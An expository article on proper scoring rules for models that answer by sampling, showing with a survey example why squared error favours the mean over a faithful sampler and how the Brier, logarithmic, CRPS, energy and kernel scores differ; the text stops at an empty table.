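# Proper scoring rules for sampled outputs: does squared error penalise faithful diversity and reward hedged answers?

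## What does it mean to score a model that answers by sampling?

A scoring rule assigns a number to a probabilistic forecast, given the outcome that followed. Meteorologists developed the idea in the middle of the twentieth century to grade statements like "70 percent chance of rain", and it has since spread to economics, statistics and machine learning. People usually want a scoring rule to be *proper*, meaning that no forecaster can expect a better score by announcing anything other than the probabilities they believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau with the first attempt, in 1950, at a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", and John McCarthy with the first clear statement of propriety, in 1956.

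This theory assumes that the forecaster reports probabilities, but many generative models produce samples instead. A language model that plays a survey respondent gives one answer, and may give a different one if someone repeats the question. A generative weather model produces one possible state of the atmosphere per run. These answers are drawn from a probability distribution, but a benchmark that compares each answer with one observed outcome and averages the errors doesn't use that distribution directly.

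### One question, three models

Suppose that, on a survey question with a scale from 0 to 100, 70% of the population answers 20 and the other 30% answers 80. A benchmark picks one respondent at random, gives a model the same question but no information about that person, and compares the two answers.

A model's *predictive distribution* is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible answers to one question. For a model that answers by sampling, it is the distribution the answers come from, whether or not anyone ever writes it down. A *draw* is a single answer from that distribution. Now let three models compete:

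- The faithful sampler answers 20 with probability 0.7 and 80 with probability 0.3, afresh each time.
- The second model always answers 38, the population mean (0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 38).
- The third model always answers 20, the most common answer.

A real model can behave much like the one that always answers 20. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked gpt-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for single draws from a distribution with 70% on option A and 30% on option B. In 200 separate calls, it answered A every time. When they swapped the two probabilities, the answer moved to B, again without the requested mixture, so the instruction affected which answer the model gave but not how often it gave it.

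### What the benchmark receives

A benchmark can receive a point answer (one summary number, such as a mean), a stated distribution (the probabilities themselves), or one or more sampled answers. A point answer and a single sampled answer look identical, which causes much of the difficulty in scoring them.

Epidemic forecasters have dealt with this by labelling each output with its type. Hubverse's *Model output*, the format guide for hubs that collect forecasts from many teams, gives every row a column for the type, which can be a mean, a median, a sample or one of several ways of stating a distribution. The guide's example has a mean of 5 for next week's disease rate and two samples of 3. These are consistent because a sample need not equal the mean. Without the label, a reader couldn't tell whether a 3 was a bad mean or a good draw.

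Samples can also include information that separate summaries leave out. If each sample covers every location and week, the collection shows whether high rates tend to occur together, which ten separate city means would not show.

Language models often state distributions too. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained models to give probabilities for real-world yes-or-no events, using five proper scoring rules as training rewards. The theory applies here without adjustment because the model's output is already a probability forecast.

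The distribution a model states can differ from the distribution it samples from. The gpt-4o that answered A 200 times out of 200 also gave the correct probabilities, 0.70 and 0.30, when Jang and colleagues asked it to describe the distribution in a single call. *Sample What You Say* (2026) therefore uses one prompt that demands exactly one outcome and nothing else, and another that asks for the name and parameters of the distribution. A score for "the model's distribution" is ambiguous unless the evaluator specifies whether it applies to the stated or the sampled distribution.

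### Scoring functions and scoring rules

A *scoring function* s(x, y) compares a point answer x with an outcome y. Examples are squared error, (x − y)², and absolute error, |x − y|. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) surveyed the 2008 volumes of leading journals and found that squared error was the most popular choice overall. In *Monthly Weather Review*, 58 of the 63 papers that reported average forecast errors used it.

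Gneiting objected that researchers ask for "some" point forecast and then apply "some" scoring function, even though the best forecast depends on which function they use. He simulated a volatile asset price and three forecasters. A statistician, who knows the process that generates the prices, predicts the true conditional mean each day (the average outcome given everything known about that day). An optimist always predicts 5, and a pessimist always predicts 0.05. The statistician has the lowest squared error, but the pessimist has the lowest absolute error (0.96 against the statistician's 0.97) and by far the lowest absolute percentage error, and the optimist has the lowest relative error.

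The remedy is to announce the scoring function in advance or to tell the forecaster which feature of the distribution to report. Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, follow earlier meteorologists in calling an instruction to report a particular feature a *directive*. A scoring function is *consistent* with a directive if following the directive gives the forecaster the lowest expected score. Squared error is consistent with "report the mean", and absolute error with "report the median".

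The mean of the survey answers is 38 and the median is 20, so each of the two constant models gives the right answer to a sensible directive, one asking for the mean and the other for the median. The faithful sampler answers 20 seven times in ten and 80 otherwise, which is not the correct answer to any request for a single fixed summary.

A *scoring rule* S(P, y) takes the whole predictive distribution P in place of a point. Suppose the outcomes really follow a distribution Q. The *expected score*, which Waghmare and Ziegel write as S(P, Q), is the average of S(P, y) over outcomes y from Q. With scores as losses, so that lower is better, the rule is proper if

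S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q,

and *strictly proper* if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. In words, the true distribution has the best expected score, and under a strictly proper rule nothing else ties with it. (Some of the literature turns the sign round and looks for the highest score. Nothing of substance changes.)

The inequality holds only on average. If the respondent is one of the 30% who answer 80, a model that put all its probability on 80 should score better on that question than the true distribution, and this is not a flaw in the rule. The inequality also doesn't determine how to rank two forecasters who are both wrong. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank them differently even with unlimited data.

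A scoring function can be turned into a scoring rule by extracting the requested feature from P and scoring that. Gneiting shows that the resulting rule is proper if the scoring function is consistent. For squared error, the evaluator calculates the mean of P and takes its squared distance from the outcome. According to *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the scoringrules software library, such rules are generally not strictly proper, because they depend on P only through the chosen feature. The faithful sampler's distribution and that of the model that always answers 38 both have mean 38, so they get the same score on every question, whatever the respondent says.

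The other route is to draw an answer from P and score the draw, as a benchmark does when it takes one sampled answer per question. Averaged over draws, this score also assigns a number to each pair of distribution and outcome, so it is formally a scoring rule too. But Gneiting's result does not guarantee that it is proper, since a draw is not the answer to any directive. The expected score averages over two independent sources of chance, which respondent the benchmark picked and which answer the model drew. For the constant models, only the respondent varies.

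### Two meanings of hedging

In machine learning, "hedging" tends to mean giving an answer in the middle. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a benchmark for global weather models, describes AI models that "hedge their bets" by predicting the mean of the possible forecasts. The resulting maps do well on some error measures but are smoother than real weather, because the average of many atmospheric states is not itself a realistic state. The answer 38 is the same kind of hedge in one dimension.

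Forecasters have long used "hedging" in a different sense. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried about "hedging" or "playing the system", where a forecaster studies the scoring scheme and then forecasts something other than what he thinks will occur. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, define a forecaster who believes the probability of an event is q and announces p as hedging whenever p differs from q. A score is proper if hedging cannot improve the forecaster's expected score.

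Hedging in Brier's sense can make a forecast more extreme. Jolliffe and Stephenson discuss a linear score, in which the penalty is the distance between the announced probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain). Suppose a forecaster believes rain has a 70% chance. Announcing 0.7 gives a penalty of 0.3 if it rains and 0.7 if it does not, so the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Announcing certain rain gives no penalty if it rains and a penalty of 1 if it does not, so the expected penalty is 0.30. The linear score is therefore improper, because the forecaster minimises the expected penalty by announcing certain rain instead of the 70% they believe.

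A *hedged answer* is an answer placed between the possible outcomes, and the offence Brier described is better called *misreporting*. Whether 38 is misreporting depends on the question. It is exactly right as a reply to "what is the average answer?", but if the question is "what would this respondent say?", a correct predictive distribution gives 38 no chance of occurring. The constant 20 is not a hedged answer, but it is misreporting if a system has to report a 70/30 distribution and returns 20 every time because that scores better. Brier had a version of this case in mind. He wanted a forecaster with no skill to announce the long-run frequencies instead of "categorically forecasting the most frequent class on every occasion".

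Taggart and Loveday observe that when developers select or tune a system by its score, the score can improve because the system has shifted towards whatever behaviour scores better, without its predictions becoming more informative. This can happen without the model deliberately gaming the score.

Under a proper scoring rule, honest reporting gives the best expected score, but a contestant on a leaderboard may care about winning instead. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) shows that a knowledgeable forecaster who is far ahead can raise her chance of finishing first by misreporting, because her score then varies less, even though it is worse on average.

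### When diversity is faithful

The faithful sampler is faithful only because people's answers vary given what the model is told, and faithfulness is defined relative to that information. *Measurability of functionals and of ideal point forecasts* (Fissler and Holzmann, 2022) defines the ideal probabilistic forecast as the conditional distribution of the outcome given an information set, so changing the information changes the ideal forecast.

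Suppose the 30% who answer 80 are exactly the people who rent their homes, and the benchmark now tells the model whether the respondent rents. The ideal forecast for a renter is 80 with certainty. A model that still draws 20 and 80 in the proportions 70 to 30 reproduces the population in aggregate, but it is no longer faithful, because its spread now reflects information it failed to use. In *The role of the information set for forecasting*, Holzmann and Eulert (2014) prove more generally that under a strictly proper rule, which gives no credit for spread itself, an ideal forecast based on more information never has a worse expected score than one based on less, and the two tie only if the forecasts coincide.

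When a question has one correct answer, any variation among a model's sampled answers means that some are wrong. If the model is uncertain about a country's capital, probabilities of 60% for one city and 40% for another might be an honest report of that uncertainty. But if it answers by sampling from that distribution, every sample that names the wrong city is a wrong answer, no matter how often other samples name the right one.

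Many questions fit neither description. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, distinguish two reasons why a question may have several valid answers. It may be underspecified, like a request for a good book that leaves out the reader's age and interests. Or it may be precise and still have many valid answers. For example, there are at least 200 known proofs that there are infinitely many primes, but the frontier models they tested gave only Euclid's in ten samples. They measure diversity as coverage of the valid answers, which distinguishes it from random noise and hallucination.

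A model could cover all 200 proofs in any proportions, however. In the survey example, the population determines how often 20 should come up, but no comparable fact determines how often a model should give Euclid's proof. Someone would have to choose a target, perhaps the rate at which textbooks print each proof, before a proper scoring rule could be used to distinguish a faithful sampler of proofs from an unfaithful one.

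## Why does squared error favour the average answer over a faithful sample?

When a benchmark squares the difference between one answer and one observed outcome, a model gets the best expected score by always returning the mean. In the survey example, the faithful sampler reproduces the 70/30 split exactly, but its expected squared error is twice as large as that of the mean. Both results hold for any distribution with a finite variance.

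### The mean has the lowest squared error

Take one question, and let Y be the answer of the randomly picked respondent. Write μ for the mean of Y and Var(Y) for its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose a model always answers c. Its error, c − Y, equals (c − μ) + (μ − Y). Squaring this sum gives (c − μ)², (μ − Y)² and a cross term, 2(c − μ)(μ − Y). The cross term averages to zero because μ − Y does, which leaves

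E(c − Y)² = Var(Y) + (c − μ)².

The first term does not depend on c, and the second is zero only when c = μ. The same argument applies to each question in a benchmark, so a model gets the best possible score by always returning the conditional mean given the input.

In the survey example, Var(Y) = 0.7 × 18² + 0.3 × 42² = 756. The model that always answers 38, the mean, therefore has an expected squared error of 756. The model that always answers 20 is 18 away from the mean, which adds 18² = 324, for a total of 1080.

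Gneiting shows that, under weak conditions, the scoring functions for which the mean is always a best point answer are exactly the Bregman functions, which include squared error. Each is built from a convex function φ. When the answer is x and the outcome is y, the penalty is the gap at y between φ and its tangent at x, which is φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x). With φ(x) = x², this gap is the squared error. Switching to another Bregman function changes the size of the penalties, but the mean remains a best point answer.

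### What a random draw adds

Now let the model answer with a draw X, which has its own mean μ_X and variance Var(X). Given the question, X is independent of Y, because the model doesn't know which respondent the benchmark picked. (This would fail if the respondents' answers had leaked into the training data.) The error is

X − Y = (X − μ_X) − (Y − μ) + (μ_X − μ).

After squaring, all the cross terms average to zero, the one between X and Y because of independence and the others because deviations from a mean average to zero. So

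E(X − Y)² = Var(Y) + Var(X) + (μ_X − μ)².

A faithful sampler has the right mean and variance, so its expected squared error is 2Var(Y), twice the minimum. In the example this is 1512. Counting mismatches gives the same result, since the draw and the respondent differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) and each mismatch produces a squared error of 60² = 3600.

This formula adds the model's variance to the expected squared error, so it penalises spread equally whether or not people really disagree. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models*, prove the same decomposition for traffic simulators, where one draw is a whole trajectory of a car following another. They call the consequence "variance collapse". If engineers tune a simulator to minimise the average squared error of its separate runs, and its spread can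 change without moving its mean, the tuning pushes its randomness towards zero even if real drivers vary.

Because the faithful sampler's expected squared error is 2Var(Y), even bad constant answers can beat it. A constant c has an expected squared error of Var(Y) + (c − μ)², which is below 2Var(Y) whenever c lies within one standard deviation of the mean. The standard deviation here is about 27.5, so any constant between 10.6 and 65.4 beats the faithful sampler. A model that always answers 11, which is lower than any respondent's answer, has an expected squared error of 1485.

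Under this protocol, sampling can't beat the best constant answer. A sampling model's expected score is a weighted average of the expected scores of its possible answers, and a weighted average is never lower than its lowest component. If a model answers 80 with probability p and 20 otherwise, its expected squared error is 1080 + 1440p. A developer who tuned p to improve the score would set it to 0, although the true probability of 80 is 0.3. The same argument applies to any function that compares a single draw with the outcome, so some constant answer always does at least as well as the faithful sampler.

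The factor of two appears in several fields. Du, Mullen and Sanders (1997) note that the error variance of a single weather forecast eventually levels off at about twice the climatological variance, the variance of the weather around its long-run average. By then the forecast has lost all useful information about its starting conditions and amounts to a random draw from the climate. *Geometric planted matchings in high dimensions* (2026), a paper on recovering a hidden pairing from noisy data, proves the doubling in a few lines and identifies one step as the Nishimori identity from statistical physics.

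### Averaging scores or averaging answers

Suppose the model answers each question m times. Language-model evaluations often score each answer separately and then average the scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) defines a model's score this way and separates the noise due to sampled answers from the noise due to the choice of questions. Extra samples reduce the first kind of noise but don't change the expected score, which for the faithful sampler is 1512 whether it answers each question once or a thousand times.

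Alternatively, the evaluator can average the m answers first and score the result. The mean of m independent draws has variance Var(X)/m, so the expected error becomes

Var(Y) + Var(X)/m + (μ_X − μ)²,

which is Var(Y)(1 + 1/m) for a faithful sampler. In the example it falls from 1512 with one draw to 1134 with two and 1008 with three, at which point the sampler overtakes the constant 20. With ten draws it is 832. The penalty for spread therefore depends on the protocol as well as on the loss, and a paper that reports "mean squared error" without saying how many draws went into each answer leaves out something that can reverse the ranking.

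Weather forecasters routinely correct for this. Their ensembles are sets of runs that represent the possible states of the atmosphere. Roberts and Leutbecher (2024), in *Unbiased evaluation and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies*, multiply the squared error of an N-member mean by N/(N + 1) so that ensemble size has no systematic effect. *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* (2026) uses the same factor for ensembles of machine-learning models that predict river flow. The factor is right only if the outcome behaves like one more member of the ensemble, as it does for a faithful sampler. It is wrong for a sampler with too much or too little spread.

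A different correction works for any sampler. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) compares how often language-model agents behave in a certain way, such as giving in, under two conditions. The squared difference between two sample averages overstates the squared difference between the underlying probabilities, so the paper subtracts an estimate of each average's variance. A benchmark evaluator can likewise subtract s²/m from each squared error, where s² is the sample variance of the m draws (with m − 1 in the denominator). Two draws are enough, and the expected score becomes Var(Y) + (μ_X − μ)².

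The faithful sampler then ties with the constant answer 38 at 756. A model that answers 0 half the time and 76 otherwise also scores 756, because its mean is 38 too. Zhou and colleagues found an equivalent problem when engineers fit the average of many simulated trajectories, where the objective can't be used to estimate a parameter that changes only the spread.

### Correlation falls too

Some benchmarks report the correlation between answers and outcomes across cases. Correlation ignores differences in scale, but sampling still lowers it.

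Let M be the conditional mean, which now varies from case to case with the input, and let the variances run over all cases. A faithful draw X and the outcome Y have M in common and are otherwise independent, so their covariance is Var(M). They also have the same overall variance, Var(Y). Therefore

corr(X, Y) = Var(M) / Var(Y),

while

corr(M, Y) = Var(M) / √(Var(M) × Var(Y)) = √(Var(M) / Var(Y)).

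The sampler's correlation with outcomes is the square of the conditional mean's. If the conditional mean correlates with outcomes at 0.5, a faithful draw correlates at 0.25, and a correlation of 0.3 for the mean falls to 0.09 for the draw. Both models use the same information equally well, but a reader of the leaderboard would probably conclude that one has much more information than the other.

Averaging draws helps here as well. Roberts (2026), in *Estimating ensemble-mean anomaly correlations and the ratio of predictable components*, treats each ensemble member as a predictable signal plus independent noise and works out how the noise weakens the correlation. For a faithful sampler whose conditional mean has correlation ρ, the formulas imply that the average of m draws has correlation

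ρ × √(mρ² / (1 + (m − 1)ρ²)).

With ρ = 0.5, this gives 0.25 for one draw, 0.38 for four and 0.44 for ten. An evaluator can also estimate the noise variance from the draws and correct for it. When the signal is weak and the data are few, the corrected correlation may exceed 1 or be undefined. Roberts argues that researchers should report such results as evidence that the data cannot resolve the signal, instead of clipping them to the permitted range as was done earlier.

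The same quantities determine R², the share of variance a model explains relative to a baseline that always answers the overall mean. The baseline's expected squared error is Var(Y) and the faithful sampler's is 2(1 − ρ²)Var(Y), so the sampler's R² is 2ρ² − 1. This is negative whenever the input explains less than half of the variance. Suppose personal details explain 40% of the variance of 756 in the survey example. A faithful sampler that uses them perfectly has an expected squared error of 907, while ignoring them and always answering 38 gives 756. This is partly why average answers are a demanding baseline in tests of simulated people.

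### The price of realistic images

The best-known version of the factor of two comes from image restoration, where an algorithm reconstructs an original picture from a blurred, noisy or low-resolution copy. Usually many originals fit the copy. Their average has the lowest squared error, but it is blurred, as the averaged weather maps were, because an average of sharp images needn't be sharp.

In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) separate two properties of an image restoration algorithm. *Distortion* is the average difference between the restored image and the original. *Perceptual quality* is how close the distribution of restored images is to the distribution of real ones, whether or not each image resembles its own original. They prove that, for any measure of distortion, a curve limits the combinations of the two that an algorithm can achieve, and that an algorithm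 on the sloping part of the curve can improve one property only by worsening the other.

They also show that perfect perceptual quality never requires more than twice the minimum squared error, because an algorithm can always draw its output from the distribution of originals given the degraded picture. This algorithm is a faithful sampler, and its squared error is exactly twice the minimum. Engineers usually report squared error as peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic scale in decibels on which higher is better. Doubling the squared error lowers this ratio by 3 dB.

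Blau and Michaeli then compared 16 algorithms that enlarge photographs fourfold. The ones with the best perceptual scores had root-mean-square errors nearly √2 times the lowest, so their squared errors were nearly double the lowest. This fits the theorem, although it doesn't show that those algorithms were faithful samplers.

The factor of two is only an upper bound on the increase in squared error that realism requires, because perfect perceptual quality is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. The restored images must match real images as a collection, but the outputs for any one degraded picture don't need the right spread. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found the minimum squared error when the overall distributions must match. It is D\* + P\*², where D\* is the lowest possible squared error without that requirement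 and P\* is the Wasserstein-2 distance between the distributions of conditional means and real outcomes. This distance is the smallest root-mean-square shift that turns one distribution into the other. The total never exceeds 2D\* and is often lower.

As a one-dimensional example, suppose the outcomes are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the conditional mean is also normally distributed and has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcomes.

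- The conditional mean has a squared error of 0.75, but its answers vary too little, with a standard deviation of 0.5 where the outcomes have 1.
- A faithful sampler has a squared error of 1.5.
- A model that doubles the conditional mean has a squared error of 1.0, and its answers follow the same distribution as the outcomes.

The doubled mean matches the population histogram with two-thirds of the faithful sampler's squared error. But it always gives the same answer for the same input, so its conditional variance is zero, while the true conditional variance is 0.75. A matching histogram is therefore weak evidence that a model is faithful on each input.

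Freirich and colleagues show that if the input reveals some components of the outcome exactly and nothing about the rest, no method that matches the overall distribution has a lower squared error than sampling. They think this condition is unlikely to hold in most practical scenarios. The survey question meets it because the model has no information about the respondent, so the full factor of two applies.

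They also prove that blending the outputs of the two extreme models, the conditional mean and the realistic model with the lowest squared error, gives the best possible tradeoff between error and realism at every point between them. The added error grows with the square of the gap closed, so partial realism adds little. In the normal example, closing half of the gap in P raises the squared error from 0.75 to 0.81, and closing the other half raises it to 1.0.

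*PRISM* (Fallah and Yang, 2026) restates the result in terms of the model's variance. It studies Schrödinger bridge models, which turn a degraded image into a restored one through a series of noisy steps. When all the distributions are normal, the conditional mean has squared error P and a sampled output has squared error P + V, where V is the variance of the sampler's output. With any finite number of steps, V is below its correct value, P, and the error approaches 2P only as the number of steps grows. A sampler with too little variance therefore has a lower squared error than a perfect one.

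They saw the same trade-off with real photographs of faces. Of the noise settings they tried, the one that suppressed variation where the blur had destroyed the most information had the best signal-to-noise ratio, 25.75 dB against 25.01 dB for ordinary white noise. It also had the worst Fréchet inception distance (how far the generated images as a group are from real ones), 14.14 against 7.87.

### Absolute error and accuracy

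Other error measures favour different answers. Average absolute error, for example, is lowest at the median. Raising a constant answer slightly brings it closer to every outcome above it and takes it further from every outcome at or below it, so the average error falls only while more than half of the outcomes lie above the answer. In the survey example, 70% of people answer 20, so the median is 20 and raising the answer from there makes the score worse.

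Exact-match accuracy measures how often the answer equals the outcome, so the best strategy is to give the most common answer every time. If two outcomes have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, this strategy matches with probability 0.7, while a faithful sampler matches with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

| Model | Squared error | Absolute error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 38 | 756 | 25.2 | 0% |
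| Always 20 | 1080 | 18.0 | 70% |
| Faithful sampler | 1512 | 25.2 | 58% |

The tie at 25.2 arises because every respondent in the example answered either 20 or 80. Between those values, the expected absolute error of a constant rises in a straight line, so always answering the mean gives the same expected error as the faithful sampler. If some respondents had answered between 20 and 80, the constant 38 would have beaten the sampler on absolute error too.

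Scoring by accuracy favours the most probable answer, which avoids the blur that comes from averaging but can distort the distribution in another way. Blau and Michaeli added noise to a set of handwritten digits and blank images, then restored each image by choosing the most probable original. One in eleven originals was blank, but any particular digit image was far rarer. As the noise increased, blanks came to dominate the restorations.

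An evaluator has to ask the model for the answer that minimises the expected error, which is the mean for squared error and the median for absolute error. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) scored the mean forecasts of five simulated forecasters with both measures. One forecaster had a lower squared error than another (0.987 against 1.229) but a higher absolute error (0.729 against 0.706). When the study applied absolute error to their medians instead, the first forecaster again had the lower error (0.686 against 0.754).

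### Why the Brier score escapes

The Brier score is also a squared error, but it is strictly proper because it scores predicted probabilities instead of a single answer. It codes the outcome as a vector with a 1 for the option that occurred and 0s elsewhere, and takes the squared distance between that vector and the vector of predicted probabilities. A 0-or-1 variable has a mean equal to its chance of being 1, so the mean of the coded outcome is the vector of true probabilities. The theorem that makes 38 the best single answer therefore also makes (0.7, 0.3) the best probability forecast.

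Suppose the options are 20, 38 and 80, with true probabilities 0.7, 0 and 0.3. Forecasting those probabilities gives an expected Brier score of 0.7 × (0.3² + 0.3²) + 0.3 × (0.7² + 0.7²) = 0.42, where lower is better. Putting all the probability on 20 scores 0.6 on average. Putting it all on 38, the answer that minimises expected squared error, scores 2 every time, the worst possible score.

The 0.42 that remains for the true distribution is the variance of the coded outcome. For a yes-or-no event, many authors score only the probability of "yes", which halves the number to 0.21. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) uses this form. It gives the expected squared error of the true probability p as p(1 − p) and treats it as the variance of the process that produces the outcomes.

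The protection disappears if an evaluator treats a single sampled answer as a forecast, with 1 for that answer and 0 for all others. The squared distance is 2 for a mismatch and 0 for a match, so the faithful sampler's expected score is 2 × 0.42 = 0.84, again twice the minimum. This score also ranks models the same way as exact-match accuracy, with "always 20" ahead of the faithful sampler.

### When the mean is the right answer

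Squared error can still be a good measure of point answers. Suppose a planner has to commit to one number a, and the loss from being wrong is proportional to (a − y)². The expected loss is lowest at the mean, even if y can never equal the mean. If the planner acted on one faithful draw instead, the expected loss would be twice as large as at the mean, so the benchmark's ranking of the draw below the constant 38 would be correct. But that ranking is not evidence about which model better describes the population.

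In image restoration, Blau and Michaeli give medical imaging as a case where accuracy may matter more than realism. Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) make a related argument about invented detail in *Looks Too Good To Be True*. They measure uncertainty by the entropy power of the restoration error, which reflects how widely the errors scatter, and prove that perfect realism requires at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the problem. They suggest that practitioners may want to put safety before perceptual quality. A doctor could mistake a sharp but invented feature for a real one, whereas a blur shows that detail is missing.

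A model that knows the whole distribution can serve this user as well, if someone extracts the right summary. In Gneiting's simulation of asset prices, the statistician who always reported the mean had an absolute error of 0.97. "Mr. Bayes", a forecaster with the same knowledge who learned the scoring function in advance, reported the median and had an error of 0.86.

Some current benchmarks for spreadsheet-like data already score summaries extracted from a model's predicted distribution, not random draws from it. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) discusses models such as TabPFN and TabICL, which output a full distribution for each case. Two widely used benchmarks, TabArena and TALENT, score these models mainly by root-mean-square error and R² on point predictions. The spread of a predicted distribution therefore doesn't lower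 a model's score, but the benchmarks also leave the rest of the distribution unassessed.

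## Which scores reward the true distribution, and how do they differ?

Squared error penalises a sampled answer for its spread, or ignores the spread if the evaluator scores only the mean. Strictly proper scoring rules avoid both problems because the true distribution has a better expected score than any other. The five most common are the logarithmic score, the Brier score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), the energy score and the kernel score, which differ widely in how they penalise wrong distributions.

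The expected score of any forecast splits into two parts. Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules*, calls the expected score of the true distribution the *entropy* and the extra cost of a different forecast the *divergence*. If outcomes follow Q and the model's distribution is P, then

S(P, Q) = S(Q, Q) + d(P, Q).

The entropy reflects how much the outcomes vary, and no forecaster can avoid it. The divergence is zero when P = Q and, under a strictly proper rule, positive otherwise. For the squared error of a mean extracted from the forecast, the entropy is the variance of the outcomes and the divergence is the squared difference between the means of P and Q, so forecast distributions with the same mean get the same expected score.

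Gneiting and Raftery prove in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005; journal version 2007) that, under mild conditions, every proper rule comes from a convex function of the distribution. The rule's divergence is the gap between that function and its tangent. This is the Bregman construction again, applied to whole distributions instead of point answers.

### Scores for stated probabilities

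The *logarithmic score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome. In the survey example, the faithful sampler gave probability 0.7 to the answer 20 and 0.3 to the answer 80, so it scores 0.36 nats when the answer is 20 and 1.20 when it is 80, an average of 0.61. The model that always answers 38 gave both real answers zero probability, so its score is always infinite. The model that always answers 20 scores a perfect 0 on 70% of questions and infinity on the rest, so its expected score is also infinite.

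The divergence of the logarithmic score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum over outcomes of q log(q/p), where q is the true probability and p the model's. A model that assigns 50/50 probabilities in the survey example has an expected score of 0.69, which is 0.08 worse than the expected score of the true distribution.

For the *Brier score*, the divergence is the squared distance between the two vectors of probabilities. A model that always answers 20 has a score of 0.6, of which 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 is divergence. For a model that always answers 38, the score is 2 and the divergence is 0.7² + 1² + 0.3² = 1.58. The remaining 0.42 in both cases is the entropy. The 50/50 model's error again adds 0.08, so the two scores can agree about moderate mistakes. They differ on confident mistakes because the Brier score never exceeds 2.

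### Scores for draws

A model that only produces samples may have no probabilities to report. The *CRPS* needs nothing but draws. If X and X′ are two independent draws from the model and y is the outcome, then

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

The first term measures how close the draws come to the outcome. Leban (2025) notes in *Energy-Tweedie* that a model could minimise this term alone by collapsing to a single point. Any comparison of single draws with outcomes has the same defect. The second term rewards spread among the draws.

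A constant model gets no credit for spread, so its CRPS is its average absolute error, which is 25.2 for the constant 38 and 18 for the constant 20. The faithful sampler's average absolute error is also 25.2, but CRPS subtracts half the average distance between two of its draws. The draws differ by 60 in 42% of pairs and are equal in the rest, so that distance averages 25.2. The sampler's CRPS is therefore 25.2 − 12.6 = 12.6, the lowest of the three.

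The factor of one half is needed for the true distribution to score best. Suppose the credit were a fraction c of the average distance between draws, and a model answered 80 with probability p and 20 otherwise. Its best choice would be p = 0.5 − 0.1/c, or zero if c is 0.2 or less. This equals the true 30% only when c = ½. With c = ¼, the model does best by answering 80 only 10% of the time, which is too little spread, and with c = 1 it does best at 40%, which is too much.

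The same fraction works for every distribution. Suppose a faithful model moves a little probability from one answer to another. In the first term, only the model's draw changes, because the respondent's answer stays the same. In the second term, both draws come from the altered distribution, so the average distance changes twice as much. Halving the second term makes the two changes cancel, so the model gains nothing from a small shift. Larger shifts don't improve its expected score either, provided that the distance is *negative definite*, as absolute distance is. Gneiting and Raftery prove that any continuous, nonnegative distance of this kind gives a proper score.

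The CRPS can also be written in terms of the Brier score. For any threshold t, "the answer is at most t" is a yes-or-no event, and the model's cumulative distribution F gives its probability, F(t). The CRPS adds up the squared errors of these probabilities over all thresholds. For thresholds between 20 and 80, the true probability is 0.7, and a model that reports it has an expected squared error of 0.21, which adds up to 0.21 × 60 = 12.6 over that range.

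The divergence is the *Cramér distance*, the area under the squared difference between the model's cumulative distribution and the true one. For every x between 20 and 80, the model that always answers 20 gives probability 1 to the outcome being at most x, while the true probability is 0.7. This difference adds 0.3² × 60 = 5.4 to the model's score, raising it from 12.6 to 18.

For outcomes that are vectors, such as the temperatures in ten cities, Gneiting and Raftery introduced the *energy score*. It replaces the absolute difference with the ordinary straight-line distance, raised to a power β between 0 and 2:

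ES = E‖X − y‖^β − ½ E‖X − X′‖^β.

Most applications use β = 1, which in one dimension gives the CRPS. Forecasting a wrong distribution instead of the true one worsens the expected score by half of the *energy distance*, 2E‖X − Y‖^β − E‖X − X′‖^β − E‖Y − Y′‖^β, where Y and Y′ are two independent outcomes. The energy distance compares the typical gap between draws from the two distributions with the typical gaps between draws from the same distribution.

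The *kernel score* generalises further by using a similarity function k, the kernel, in place of a distance. As scoringrules defines it,

S = ½ k(y, y) + ½ E k(X, X′) − E k(X, y).

Draws that resemble the outcome lower the score, and draws that resemble each other raise it. Reporting a wrong distribution instead of the true one raises the expected score by half the squared *maximum mean discrepancy* between them. This discrepancy is the distance between the two distributions' average features, where the kernel k determines the list of features that represents each answer. If k is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, the kernel score is half the Brier score. Kernel scores can in principle handle objects like sentences, because anyone can propose a similarity function for them.

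### What squared error leaves out

The energy score is strictly proper for every exponent below 2, but not at 2. With an exponent of 2, the first term is the average squared distance from a draw to the outcome, which equals (μ_X − y)² + Var(X) in one dimension. The score then subtracts half the average squared distance between two independent draws, which is half of 2Var(X), or Var(X). The variance cancels, leaving only the squared error of the mean.

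| Distance between two answers | Sampler's distance to outcome | Sampler's credit | Sampler's score | Always 38 | Always 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
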